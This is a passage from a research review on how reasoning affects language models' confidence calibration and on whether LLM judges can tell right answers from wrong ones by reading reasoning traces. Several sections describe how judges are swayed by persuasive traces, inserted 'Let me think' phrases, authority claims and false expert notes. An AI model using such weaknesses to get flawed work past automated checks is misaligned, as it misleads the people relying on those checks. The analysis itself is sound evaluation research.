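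However, the 0.84 figure probably overstates how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The factual set combined fairly easy trivia with obscure questions from SimpleQA, so a model could get a high AUROC just by being less confident on the obscure ones. The task is harder within a single set. Zeng and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.611 for the same model on SimpleQA alone, and Yoon and colleagues found 0.782 on TriviaQA. Podolak and Verma do report that the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grew with reasoning in all five sources, though the samples were small and the results noisy.

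They give no ECE, but their averages set a lower limit on it. Overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when we average over all answers, but it can't cancel in the ECE, so

ECE ≥ |overall accuracy − overall average score|.

After reasoning, the model got 63% of answers right. Its confidence averaged 95% on those and 80% on the rest, or about 89% overall, so the ECE was at least 0.26. Before reasoning, the ECE must have been above 0.45, because only 41% of answers were right and confidence on the wrong ones was higher than after reasoning. The gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore also shrank, mostly because accuracy rose, but the model remained badly overconfident.

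The prompt may also have helped, because it included instructions not to overestimate confidence and to keep re-evaluating it while reasoning. Some of the reasoning tested was therefore about confidence, which a model might not consider without such instructions.

### Ten short answers or one longer trace

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, usually beats stated confidence. Podolak and Verma suspected that this was because it uses more computation. Ten short answers take roughly 14 times as many tokens as one short answer with a percentage. They therefore compared ten answers without reasoning against a single answer whose reasoning trace was about as long as the ten answers combined.

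| Method | Tokens | Factual: accuracy / AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | about 15 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, with reasoning | about 220 | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | about 180–240 | 0.47 / 0.89 | 0.25 / 0.86 |

On factual questions, semantic entropy lost most of its lead over stated confidence when both had equal budgets. On mathematics it still led by 0.13, so computation can't be the whole explanation. Stated confidence matched it on mathematics only at about 3,500 tokens.

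The two methods also scored different answers. Semantic entropy scored the most common of the ten short answers, which was right for only a quarter of the mathematics problems. Stated confidence scored the reasoned answers, and more than half of those were right. Identifying the few problems a model can solve without reasoning is a different task from finding the mistakes it still makes when it reasons, so a cleaner experiment would apply both methods to the same answers. On mathematics, the reasoned version is clearly better for a user who wants a correct answer as well as a score.

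### What a second model can learn from the trace

Podolak and Verma asked where a model's stated confidence percentage comes from. The model may have usable information about its own uncertainty before it writes anything, or only after it has written out alternatives. In the second case, another reader of the reasoning trace should be able to recover the uncertainty from it.

The researchers gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model from OpenAI, which first listed the candidate answers in each trace. They turned each list into lettered options, including one for "other" or "unknown". GPT-4o-mini then predicted which option R1-Distill would choose, without having to judge whether any answer was correct. The researchers computed the entropy of its probabilities for the options, which is high when the trace leaves it unclear which answer will follow.

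After R1-Distill had reasoned for about 3,400 tokens, this entropy identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, and R1-Distill's own stated confidence reached 0.851. The two scores agreed only weakly when there was no trace to read, and agreed more as the trace became longer.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the trace contains nearly all the information behind the stated confidence. The similar AUROCs are consistent with that, but two scores can be equally good at finding errors while relying on different evidence. The rank correlation between the two scores here was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful.

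The design also has a flaw, because the number of answer options could hint at whether R1-Distill was right. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to list candidate answers and to add the correct answer and R1-Distill's final answer to the list. These were a single option when R1-Distill was right and two options when it was wrong. The effect may be small, since an option that the trace never mentions should get little probability, but the researchers didn't measure it.

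The experiment also does not show that the model had no information about its uncertainty before reasoning, although they claim it does. Even without reasoning, stated confidence on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.66. A model's internal activations may also contain information that the model fails to express as a percentage.

### Three results that seem to point the other way

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI offers these three levels as a setting, and the researchers gave Claude token budgets estimated to match them. Averaged over the two models and five benchmarks, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The results were more mixed than the claim in their abstract that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

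The effect of raising reasoning effort from low to high depended on the benchmark. On the science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several implicit reasoning steps, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by much more.

The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. For these questions, ECE equals the average stated confidence, because accuracy is zero in every bin. Between low and high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

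That change is undesirable, but it doesn't prove that confidence became less informative. If confidence also rose by 7 points on the right answers, the ranking of answers by confidence would stay the same. If it rose by 15 points on those answers, the ranking would probably improve. Mei and colleagues report neither AUROC nor a matching figure for questions that the models always got right.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning budget can be set from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The first task used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model saw each statement without its label and had to predict the label. The second task used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International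 Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. On the cancer classifications, reasoning lowered accuracy from the start (66.9% to 62.4%). The model also increasingly overstated how sure the experts were. With the labels converted to numbers, its average prediction for the climate statements was 6% above the experts' without reasoning and 21.3% above at 384 tokens. For the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

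Lacombe and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they never asked the model for the probability that its own prediction was right. When the model labels a statement "very high confidence", it is predicting how confident climate scientists are in that statement. It could be wrong about that and still, if asked, give its answer only a 40% chance of being correct. The study is good evidence that more reasoning can bias an answer, but it doesn't measure the calibration of stated confidence in the sense used here.

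In the third paper, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, 47 trick questions, with instructions ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They ran each condition three times. They also planned to test a 70-billion-parameter model but ran it only without reasoning.

| Prompted reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
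|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs can't be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns. As shown above, the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet here it is smaller in every row. The paper's claim that calibration was worst with light reasoning depends on these ECEs.

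The gap between Llama's average confidence and its accuracy halved from no reasoning to heavy reasoning. Its accuracy rose by 28 points, while its average confidence, calculated by adding the gap to the accuracy, rose only from 95% to 98%. The usable data therefore indicate less overconfidence with more reasoning. This evidence is unreliable, though, because only 42% of the responses contained an answer and a confidence that could be scored, and unusable responses may well be more common when the model is unsure.

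Hiremath and Hiremath also offer a theory of why long reasoning might cause overconfidence. In their theory, the first few words commit the reasoning model to a hypothesis, later words tend to support it, and confidence rises with the amount of support. They conclude that extra reasoning adds confidence without adding accuracy. This follows directly from their assumption that correctness is fixed at the start, which fails for their own data, in which accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. The theory may still describe questions on which the model keeps its first hypothesis.

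### Why the conclusions differ

Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is 0.2 and its AUROC is 0.5. With more reasoning it gives the same answers, but its confidence rises to 0.95 on the right ones and 0.8 on the wrong ones. Its AUROC rises to 1, but its ECE also rises, to 0.425. A researcher using AUROC could report that reasoning made confidence much better, while one using ECE could report that it made overconfidence much worse, though recalibration would fix the overconfidence.

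But differences in measures can't explain all of the conflicting results. Podolak and Verma found that average confidence on wrong answers fell with reasoning, while Mei and colleagues found that nearly the same quantity rose. One difference is that Mei and colleagues followed a fixed group of questions that the model always got wrong, while in Podolak and Verma's experiment the group of wrong answers changed as reasoning corrected some of them. That matters less for the factual questions, where accuracy barely changed.

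A more important difference is that Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning at all, while Mei and colleagues started from low effort, at which the models already reason before answering. Most of the improvement Podolak and Verma found came in the first few hundred tokens. Going from there to 3,400 tokens raised the AUROC only from about 0.80 to 0.85. GPT-5, a newer model, shows the same early benefit. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that GPT-5's numerical confidence on SimpleQA was better calibrated with about 1,000 reasoning tokens than with none. Its stated confidence was still poor, with an ECE of 0.43 and an AUROC of 0.72 in the paper's main comparison of models on that benchmark.

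The broadest test of going from low to high reasoning effort found no clear effect on calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models gave a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Across all nine models, this rate did not differ significantly between low, medium and high effort. Higher effort did widen the ranges relative to the estimates, which expresses less confidence, but not by enough to improve calibration. Some models answered fewer questions at low effort, and apparently easier ones, which makes the comparison between levels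 less exact.

| Change in reasoning | Effect on ranking (AUROC) | Effect on level |
|---|---|---|
| None to some | Large gain for R1-Distill | Better for R1-Distill, GPT-5 and prompted Llama |
| Some to more | Small gain for R1-Distill | Mixed for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; no clear change across nine models in 2026 |

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. When more reasoning can find the answer, as on many GPQA questions, accuracy rises to match confidence. When the answer depends on a fact the model lacks, further reasoning adds no new evidence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. At low reasoning effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With longer reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly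 sure it's 2005", which was wrong. In general, wrong answers appeared earlier and more often in the longer traces.

Repetition can inflate a model's token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, on 200 visual mathematics problems. The model answered each problem several times, with its earlier traces and answers still in its context. After a single round, the probability it gave to its answer's tokens was close to 1, though its accuracy was not improving. Stated confidence might behave differently, since a model can write "60%" after an answer whose tokens had probabilities near 1.

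*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on tasks with many valid solutions, longer reasoning traces went with lower stated confidence and less overconfidence. A plausible explanation is that a model finds more solutions as it keeps looking, which gives it reason to suspect that its list was incomplete. If a question has only one answer, further reasoning may just lead the model to the same answer again.

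None of these studies reports how AUROC changes between low and high effort in a commercial reasoning model, which is the comparison most useful to someone choosing a setting. Podolak and Verma measured ranking over a wide range of reasoning budgets, but only in one open model, which they forced to continue when it would have stopped. None of the studies measured confidence in verdicts on proofs or programs, where extra reasoning could uncover an error. A good experiment would give the same questions to current models at every effort level, including no reasoning where possible, and report both measures, with separate averages for questions the model always gets right and those it always gets wrong.

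### Asking for flaws in a second pass

A model can also use extra computation to check an existing trace. Mei and colleagues gave a model's trace and answer to a fresh session of the same model, which couldn't change the answer, and asked how likely it was to be right. They tried three prompts. The first neutrally asked the model to think about the trace, the second asked it to identify flaws, and the third also asked for flaws but left out the original confidence.

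The tests covered o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. On average, the neutral prompt slightly raised the expected calibration error (ECE), while the two prompts that asked for flaws lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. In one example, a model was 75% confident that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, but the correct year was 1969. In the second pass, the model noted that the trace relied on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the confidence to 20%.

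The second pass improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude's worse, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The averages don't show this difference. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude had started out the best calibrated of the three, so it had less overconfidence to remove.

A chemistry question from GPQA, which both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, illustrates the difference. Claude's original confidence was 90%, and in all three second passes it approved of the reasoning and raised its confidence to 95%. o3-mini began at 95% and stayed there with the neutral prompt, but dropped to 75% and 80% with the two prompts to look for flaws. It still didn't find the mistake. It criticized the explanation for lacking detail but called the wrong answer plausible. This may be partly because o3-mini's actual reasoning is hidden,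 so the second session had only the account of it in o3-mini's response.

If asking a model for flaws makes it less confident in every answer, the ECE will improve wherever the model was overconfident, even if it finds no errors. The ECE should also get worse on easier questions where the original confidence was about right, and the third prompt did raise it slightly on StrategyQA. Without AUROCs for the two passes, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding errors and how much from lowering confidence in general. Recalibration on labelled answers can also lower confidence, with less compute.

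## Can an untrained judge tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading the trace?

A language model prompted to check answers usually does better than guessing, but showing it the trace doesn't reliably improve its judgment. Traces mostly contain reasons for accepting the answer, and many judges accept it more readily after reading them, whether or not it is right. The size of this effect depends on the judge, the model that wrote the trace, and the kind of score, since a judge whose yes-or-no verdicts are nearly useless may still rank answers fairly well.

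### Ten judges, with and without the trace

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests this most directly. Reasoning models answered questions from four datasets: Natural Questions (simple factual questions), HotpotQA (factual questions that need several steps), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Ten language models then judged each answer, once without its trace and once with it.

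Tu and colleagues instructed each judge to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and nothing else, so the judges couldn't reason before deciding. They count "certain" as passing the answer and "uncertain" as rejecting it. They class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges, because of their size and their own accuracy on factual questions, and the other seven as weak.

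Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 116 of 500 Natural Questions right. The table shows how two judges, one of them Qwen3-8B itself, assessed its answers.

| Judge | Trace shown | Right answers passed (of 116) | Wrong answers passed (of 384) | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 98 | 191 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 111 | 329 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 105 | 110 | 49% |
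| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 65 | 29 | 69% |

Qwen3-8B accepted 88.0% of all answers when given the trace, up from 57.8% without it. Only 25% of the answers it accepted with the trace were right, barely more than the 23% of all answers that were right. With the trace, it accepted 170 wrong answers that it had rejected without it.

Claude instead became stricter when it saw the trace. It passed 94 answers, down from 215 without it, and the share of passed answers that were right rose from 49% to 69%. But it also rejected 51 right answers, up from 11.

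These counts come from the percentages in the paper. Its "overconfidence" column gives the wrong answers that were passed as a share of all answers, rather than of the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's overconfidence of 65.8% with the trace means that 329 of the 500 answers were wrong but passed, which is 86% of the wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues mainly measure agreement, the share of verdicts that match the truth. Claude's agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the trace, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. But a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, so DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better than that even with the trace. GPT-4o scored 74.0% with and without the trace. The best judge without traces was the reasoning model GLM-Z1, at 79.4%, although Tu and colleagues class it as weak, and its agreement fell to 52.8% with traces.

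### Why 94% agreement can be worthless

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the traces, but it became worse at catching errors. It passed 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the traces, compared with 12 without them. Agreement still rose because 470 of the 500 answers were right and Qwen3-8B recognised more of those. With the traces, it passed 495 answers in total, and a judge that passed all 500 would have scored almost the same, at 94.0%.

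Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set from MATH500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, so a judge that passes every answer scores only 50%. Seeing the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%, because it passed 59 of the wrong answers instead of 37. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 58 of the 70 wrong answers without the trace and 61 with it, so a judge that is strong on factual questions can be very weak on mathematics. Of the six judges, only the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved with the trace, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

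Traces can still help a judge that has no chance to do a calculation itself. Claude rejected 204 of DeepSeek-V3.1's 478 right answers to the GSM8K questions when it couldn't see the trace, but only 56 when it could. It also accepted more of the 22 wrong answers with the trace, 6 instead of 3.

### More convincing traces

DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled the strong judges too. The model got 232 of 500 Natural Questions right and 268 wrong. With the traces, GPT-4o accepted 234 of the wrong answers, up from 46 without them, and Claude accepted 169, up from 31. Claude also rejected more right answers (52, up from 19). The share of its accepted answers that were right fell from 87% to 52%.

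Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces are plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They didn't measure plausibility, so this explanation is untested. Whatever the cause, a judge may become more selective when it reads one model's traces but too trusting when it reads another's.

Untrained judges can reject right answers when the trace contains irrelevant text. One test added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, to Qwen3-8B's traces for a set of Natural Questions on which 44.8% of its answers were right. With these sentences at the start of the trace, the share of answers that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1's share fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, which means it rejected at least 219 of the 224 right answers. Putting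 the same sentences at the end had less effect on most judges, and GPT-4o then passed 39.2% of the answers.

The researchers next made some of the inserted sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. One false sentence lowered GPT-4o's pass rate further, to 13.4%, but adding more didn't consistently lower it again. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate hardly changed with any of the changes to the traces and stayed at or above 87%.

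In this experiment, the researchers added the stray facts after the model had answered, so they carried no information about whether the answer was right. In other settings, a judge might reasonably take stray facts as a sign that the answering model had malfunctioned.

### Why a wrong trace can persuade

A trace can stay coherent after an early mistake, and a judge that checks only whether the steps fit together will then find nothing wrong. In an example from Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. It first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story around the wrong person, and the weak judges accepted it.

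*C2-Faith* (2026) points to a similar weakness in OpenAI's o4-mini, which judged reasoning containing a deliberately altered step. When o4-mini missed the altered step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". That wording partly restates the verdict, so the kind of step it missed is more informative. Explicit mathematical expressions were more common in the errors it caught, and procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" were more common in the errors it missed. A judge can check an equation, but it may accept a vaguely described step because it sounds right.

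Judges may also treat text that merely looks like reasoning as evidence that an answer is right. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark named THEATER. Seventeen models chose between a right and a wrong option, both on factual exam questions and on pairs of responses from human-preference datasets. One version of the test inserted a phrase such as "Let me think" between the two options. Accuracy typically fell by 2% to 9% on the factual questions and by up to 15% on the preference pairs.

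The wrong option always came second in that version, directly after the inserted phrase. One of the phrases expressed a second thought, which a reader could easily take as a correction in favour of the option that followed. The drop may therefore be due more to the phrases' meaning than to their resemblance to reasoning.

A second version of THEATER avoids this problem by randomising the order of the options and adding a made-up argument for the wrong option at the end. The shortest argument, a bare assertion such as "most experts agree", did the most harm. This suggests that claimed authority sways models at least as much as the form of reasoning does.

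Reasoning models resisted the made-up arguments better than chat models did on factual questions, but with the short phrases they kept their original choice about 10% less often. A warning in the prompt raised accuracy by 6% to 10% on chemistry questions with the short phrases. On the most vulnerable preference set, warnings mostly didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Even a judge given the correct answer can credit a response for its reasoning alone. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes eight mathematics responses that stopped partway through the reasoning without giving a final answer, but which a judge with the reference answer still marked as correct. Such cases were rare in a sample of 997 responses. To avoid this kind of bias, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) withholds the trace and shows the judge only the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded.

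### Checking the answer instead of the steps

Tu and colleagues' judges had to decide without reasoning first. A judge that can reason first may solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the model's. This is often a good way to check the answer, but it doesn't work well for checking the argument behind it.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks with VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset of 1,001 mathematics solutions that reach the expected answer by flawed reasoning. The researchers made them from sound solutions by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, removing a needed fact from the question, or having a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, set to high effort, then graded each solution from 0 to 3. The researchers counted only a 3 as acceptance.

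| Task | Accuracy of the nine models |
|---|---|
| Solving the problems | at least 94.7% |
| Accepting sound solutions with right answers | at least 90.5% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with wrong answers | at least 97.4% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with right answers (VAIR) | 25.2% (o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) |

GPT-5 rejected 51.6% of the VAIR solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 79%. Newer models did better, but all of them did poorly on missing steps.

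One circular solution was for a problem about a boy who has 60 toy cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks. It stated that there must be 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and showed no calculation. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which the student had not written.

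Sun and colleagues call this answer confirmation bias. To test it, they took solutions that four open models had accepted despite flawed reasoning, and changed the correct final answer by adding 1, leaving the reasoning alone. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of them. Replacing only the models' internal activations for the answer had a similar effect. The models were right to reject the altered solutions, but the reversals show that their earlier acceptance had depended heavily on the answer.

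Some of the flaws are debatable. A lenient teacher might give a shuffled solution full marks because it contains every step, although the instructions included an example that lost marks for shuffled steps. People also struggled with missing steps, scoring close to chance. Overall, 195 people rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 80.8% accuracy when solving problems. Their problems all came from GSM8K, the easier of the two main sources, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models'.

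These results are more encouraging than they seem for estimating whether an answer is correct, because the answers in VAIR are right and a judge that accepts them makes no mistake about the answer. The models almost always rejected solutions with wrong answers. In a follow-up with 240 wrong solutions written in the style of the genuine ones, five models still rejected between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

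The weakness matters when the argument itself needs checking, as in a proof. It probably also matters when the problem is too hard for the judge to solve, because the judge then has no answer of its own for comparison and must rely on checking the steps. VAIR doesn't test this case, because the models could solve nearly all of its problems.

Reasoning first also doesn't help if the judge doesn't check the relevant thing. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judged the credibility of sources with reasoning on and off. They treated sources with impossible statistics about the same as sources with valid ones in both modes.

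### A shifted threshold or a worse ranking?

A judge that passes too many wrong answers may rank answers badly, or it may rank them well but use too low a threshold. The second problem is easier to fix if the judge gives graded scores.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models judged 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about images. Each answer appeared without an explanation, with a short justification, or with step-by-step reasoning. Adding step-by-step reasoning lowered the average share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 42.4% to 28.6%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 11.7%.

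The researchers analysed these shares with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no decisions. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The judge's ability to discriminate is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

and its threshold c is the average of the same two terms. A judge with d′ = 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts more readily.

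Showing the judges the reasoning lowered c by an average of 0.45 and hardly changed d′. A short justification had nearly the same effect. The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient, but not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even without explanations, only about 58% of their verdicts were right.

Two control conditions suggest that an explanation has to support the particular answer to persuade a judge. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

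The same formula can be applied to Tu and colleagues' counts. Without the trace, Claude rejected 274 of the 384 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B (71%) and 11 of the 116 right ones (9%), which gives d′ = 0.56 + 1.31 = 1.87. With the trace, it rejected 355 wrong answers (92%) and 51 right ones (44%), which gives d′ = 1.44 + 0.15 = 1.59. If the judge's underlying scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, then

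AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the inverse of z. The next table gives the AUROCs that Tu and colleagues' Natural Questions results imply under this assumption.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: without / with trace | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: without / with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.66 |
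| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.62 |

These estimates are rough, and differences of a few hundredths could be noise. Still, Claude's higher agreement on Qwen3-8B's answers seems to come from a stricter threshold, which raises agreement when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. There is no sign that the traces helped Claude separate right answers from wrong ones, so this result doesn't seem to support Tu and colleagues' conclusion that strong judges can use reasoning to judge better.

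Reading DeepSeek-V3.1's traces shifted the judges' threshold and also made all four much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a different cutoff could not fix. Claude went from the best of the four to the worst.

### Graded scores from the same kind of judge

A right-or-wrong verdict leaves out most of what a judge could report. If a judge's scores range from 0.7 for doubtful answers to 0.99 for good ones, a cutoff of 0.5 passes them all, and the verdicts look worthless even though the scores rank the answers well.

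In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open chat models solve problems from GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from. Each model then read its own solutions, including the reasoning. The untrained judge's graded score was P(True), the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether a solution was correct.

| Judge | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on MATH |
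|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.848 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.696 |

Two of these three models ranked answers well, though all three are small and none was trained for long reasoning. The 5% of GSM8K answers that Qwen2.5 scored lowest contain 31% of all its errors. At least some untrained judges can therefore track correctness.

By contrast, Tu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size, accepted 26 of 30 wrong answers on GSM8K as correct. Part of the difference probably comes from using graded scores instead of verdicts. The prompts and models also differed, and Gulati and Wunder's judges read ordinary worked solutions instead of a reasoning model's long traces. Neither study compared verdicts and graded scores on the same long traces.

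Gulati and Wunder's results concern ranking, not calibration, but ranking is all that matters when choosing a fixed number of answers to check. Judges don't always rank answers well, though, and the Llama3-70B judge described in the first section did little better than guessing.

A classifier trained on the judge's internal activations had a higher AUROC than the judge's "yes" probability in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. But when Gulati and Wunder trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, the untrained judge, which has no training set, did better in five of six cases. The change of questions may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the models' numerical precision and the permitted solution length also differed between the datasets.

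### Recent judges, and judges with tools

Step-by-step explanations affected the newest models in Cai and colleagues' experiment differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly affected, rejecting 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5% with one. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 28.1% to 34.4%, although explanations made it more lenient on a separate dataset. GPT-5.4 fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Together with the VAIR results, this suggests that some recent judges, but not all, resist persuasive explanations much better than older ones. It is unknown whether a frontier model of late 2026 gains or loses from reading a trace, because none of these experiments asked one for a probability on the same text answers with and without their traces.

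A judge with tools can run the code or query the database, so it doesn't have to rely on the trace. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the work of AI agents. The judges saw the full record of what the agent had done and could inspect the result. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. The expert's verdict always contradicted the one the judge had reached without that sentence.

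This false note led the judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the work, deferring to the expert. In most of the Claude judges' harmful reversals (67% for Sonnet and 75% for Opus), the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too early.

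An expert's opinion is normally good evidence, so a judge that ignored it completely would also make mistakes. By design, every note shown to a judge with a correct verdict was false, so the 40% is a worst case, and the error rate with honest reviewers should be different. But the judges deferred to the notes even after seeing decisive evidence themselves. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

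On four of the five datasets, telling the judge that the work had failed did more damage than telling it that the work had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the agents' records often included passing tests. Instructions meant to counter the bias reduced harmful reversals but also prevented some helpful corrections. It is safer to collect the judge's score before showing it anyone else's opinion, then combine the two.

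## Which measurable signs in a trace predict a wrong answer?

A program can look for signs of error in a trace without asking a model to judge the answer. For example, it can measure the trace's length, count expressions of doubt, or check whether quotations appear in their source. Several of these signs rank answers about as well as stated confidence does, and combining one with stated confidence usually works better than using either alone. But most miss errors that a model makes consistently and without hesitation.

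The methods differ in what they require:

| Sign | What the user needs | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | The trace or its token count | None |
| Doubts relative to checks | The trace, and 90 earlier traces from the same model | None |
| Token probabilities along the trace | The 20 highest token probabilities at every step | 900 questions with known answers |
| Fit between a verdict and its analysis | The analysis and the source document | About 500 or more |
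| Claims that fail a database lookup | The trace and suitable databases | None |
| Prediction for an altered question | Equations in the trace, and one more answer from the model | None |
| Agreement between samples | At least two full answers per question | None |
| Predicted agreement | Two answers to each of several hundred earlier questions | None |

### Wrong answers tend to have longer traces

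The simplest sign is the number of tokens in the trace, where a longer trace counts as lower confidence. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested this sign on four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, ten datasets and three ways of asking for confidence. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.03 of that of stated confidence. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.62 on the graduate-level exam SuperGPQA to 0.81 on TriviaQA. Length worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

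Length and stated confidence often disagree about which answers are doubtful, so it helps to combine them. Devic and colleagues put both on a common scale and subtracted one from the other:

score = (c − mean of c) / (s.d. of c) − (L − mean of L) / (s.d. of L)

Here c is the stated confidence, L is the trace length, and s.d. is the standard deviation over a batch of answers. This score outperformed both of its parts in 110 of the 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Like semantic entropy, it only ranks answers and is not a probability.

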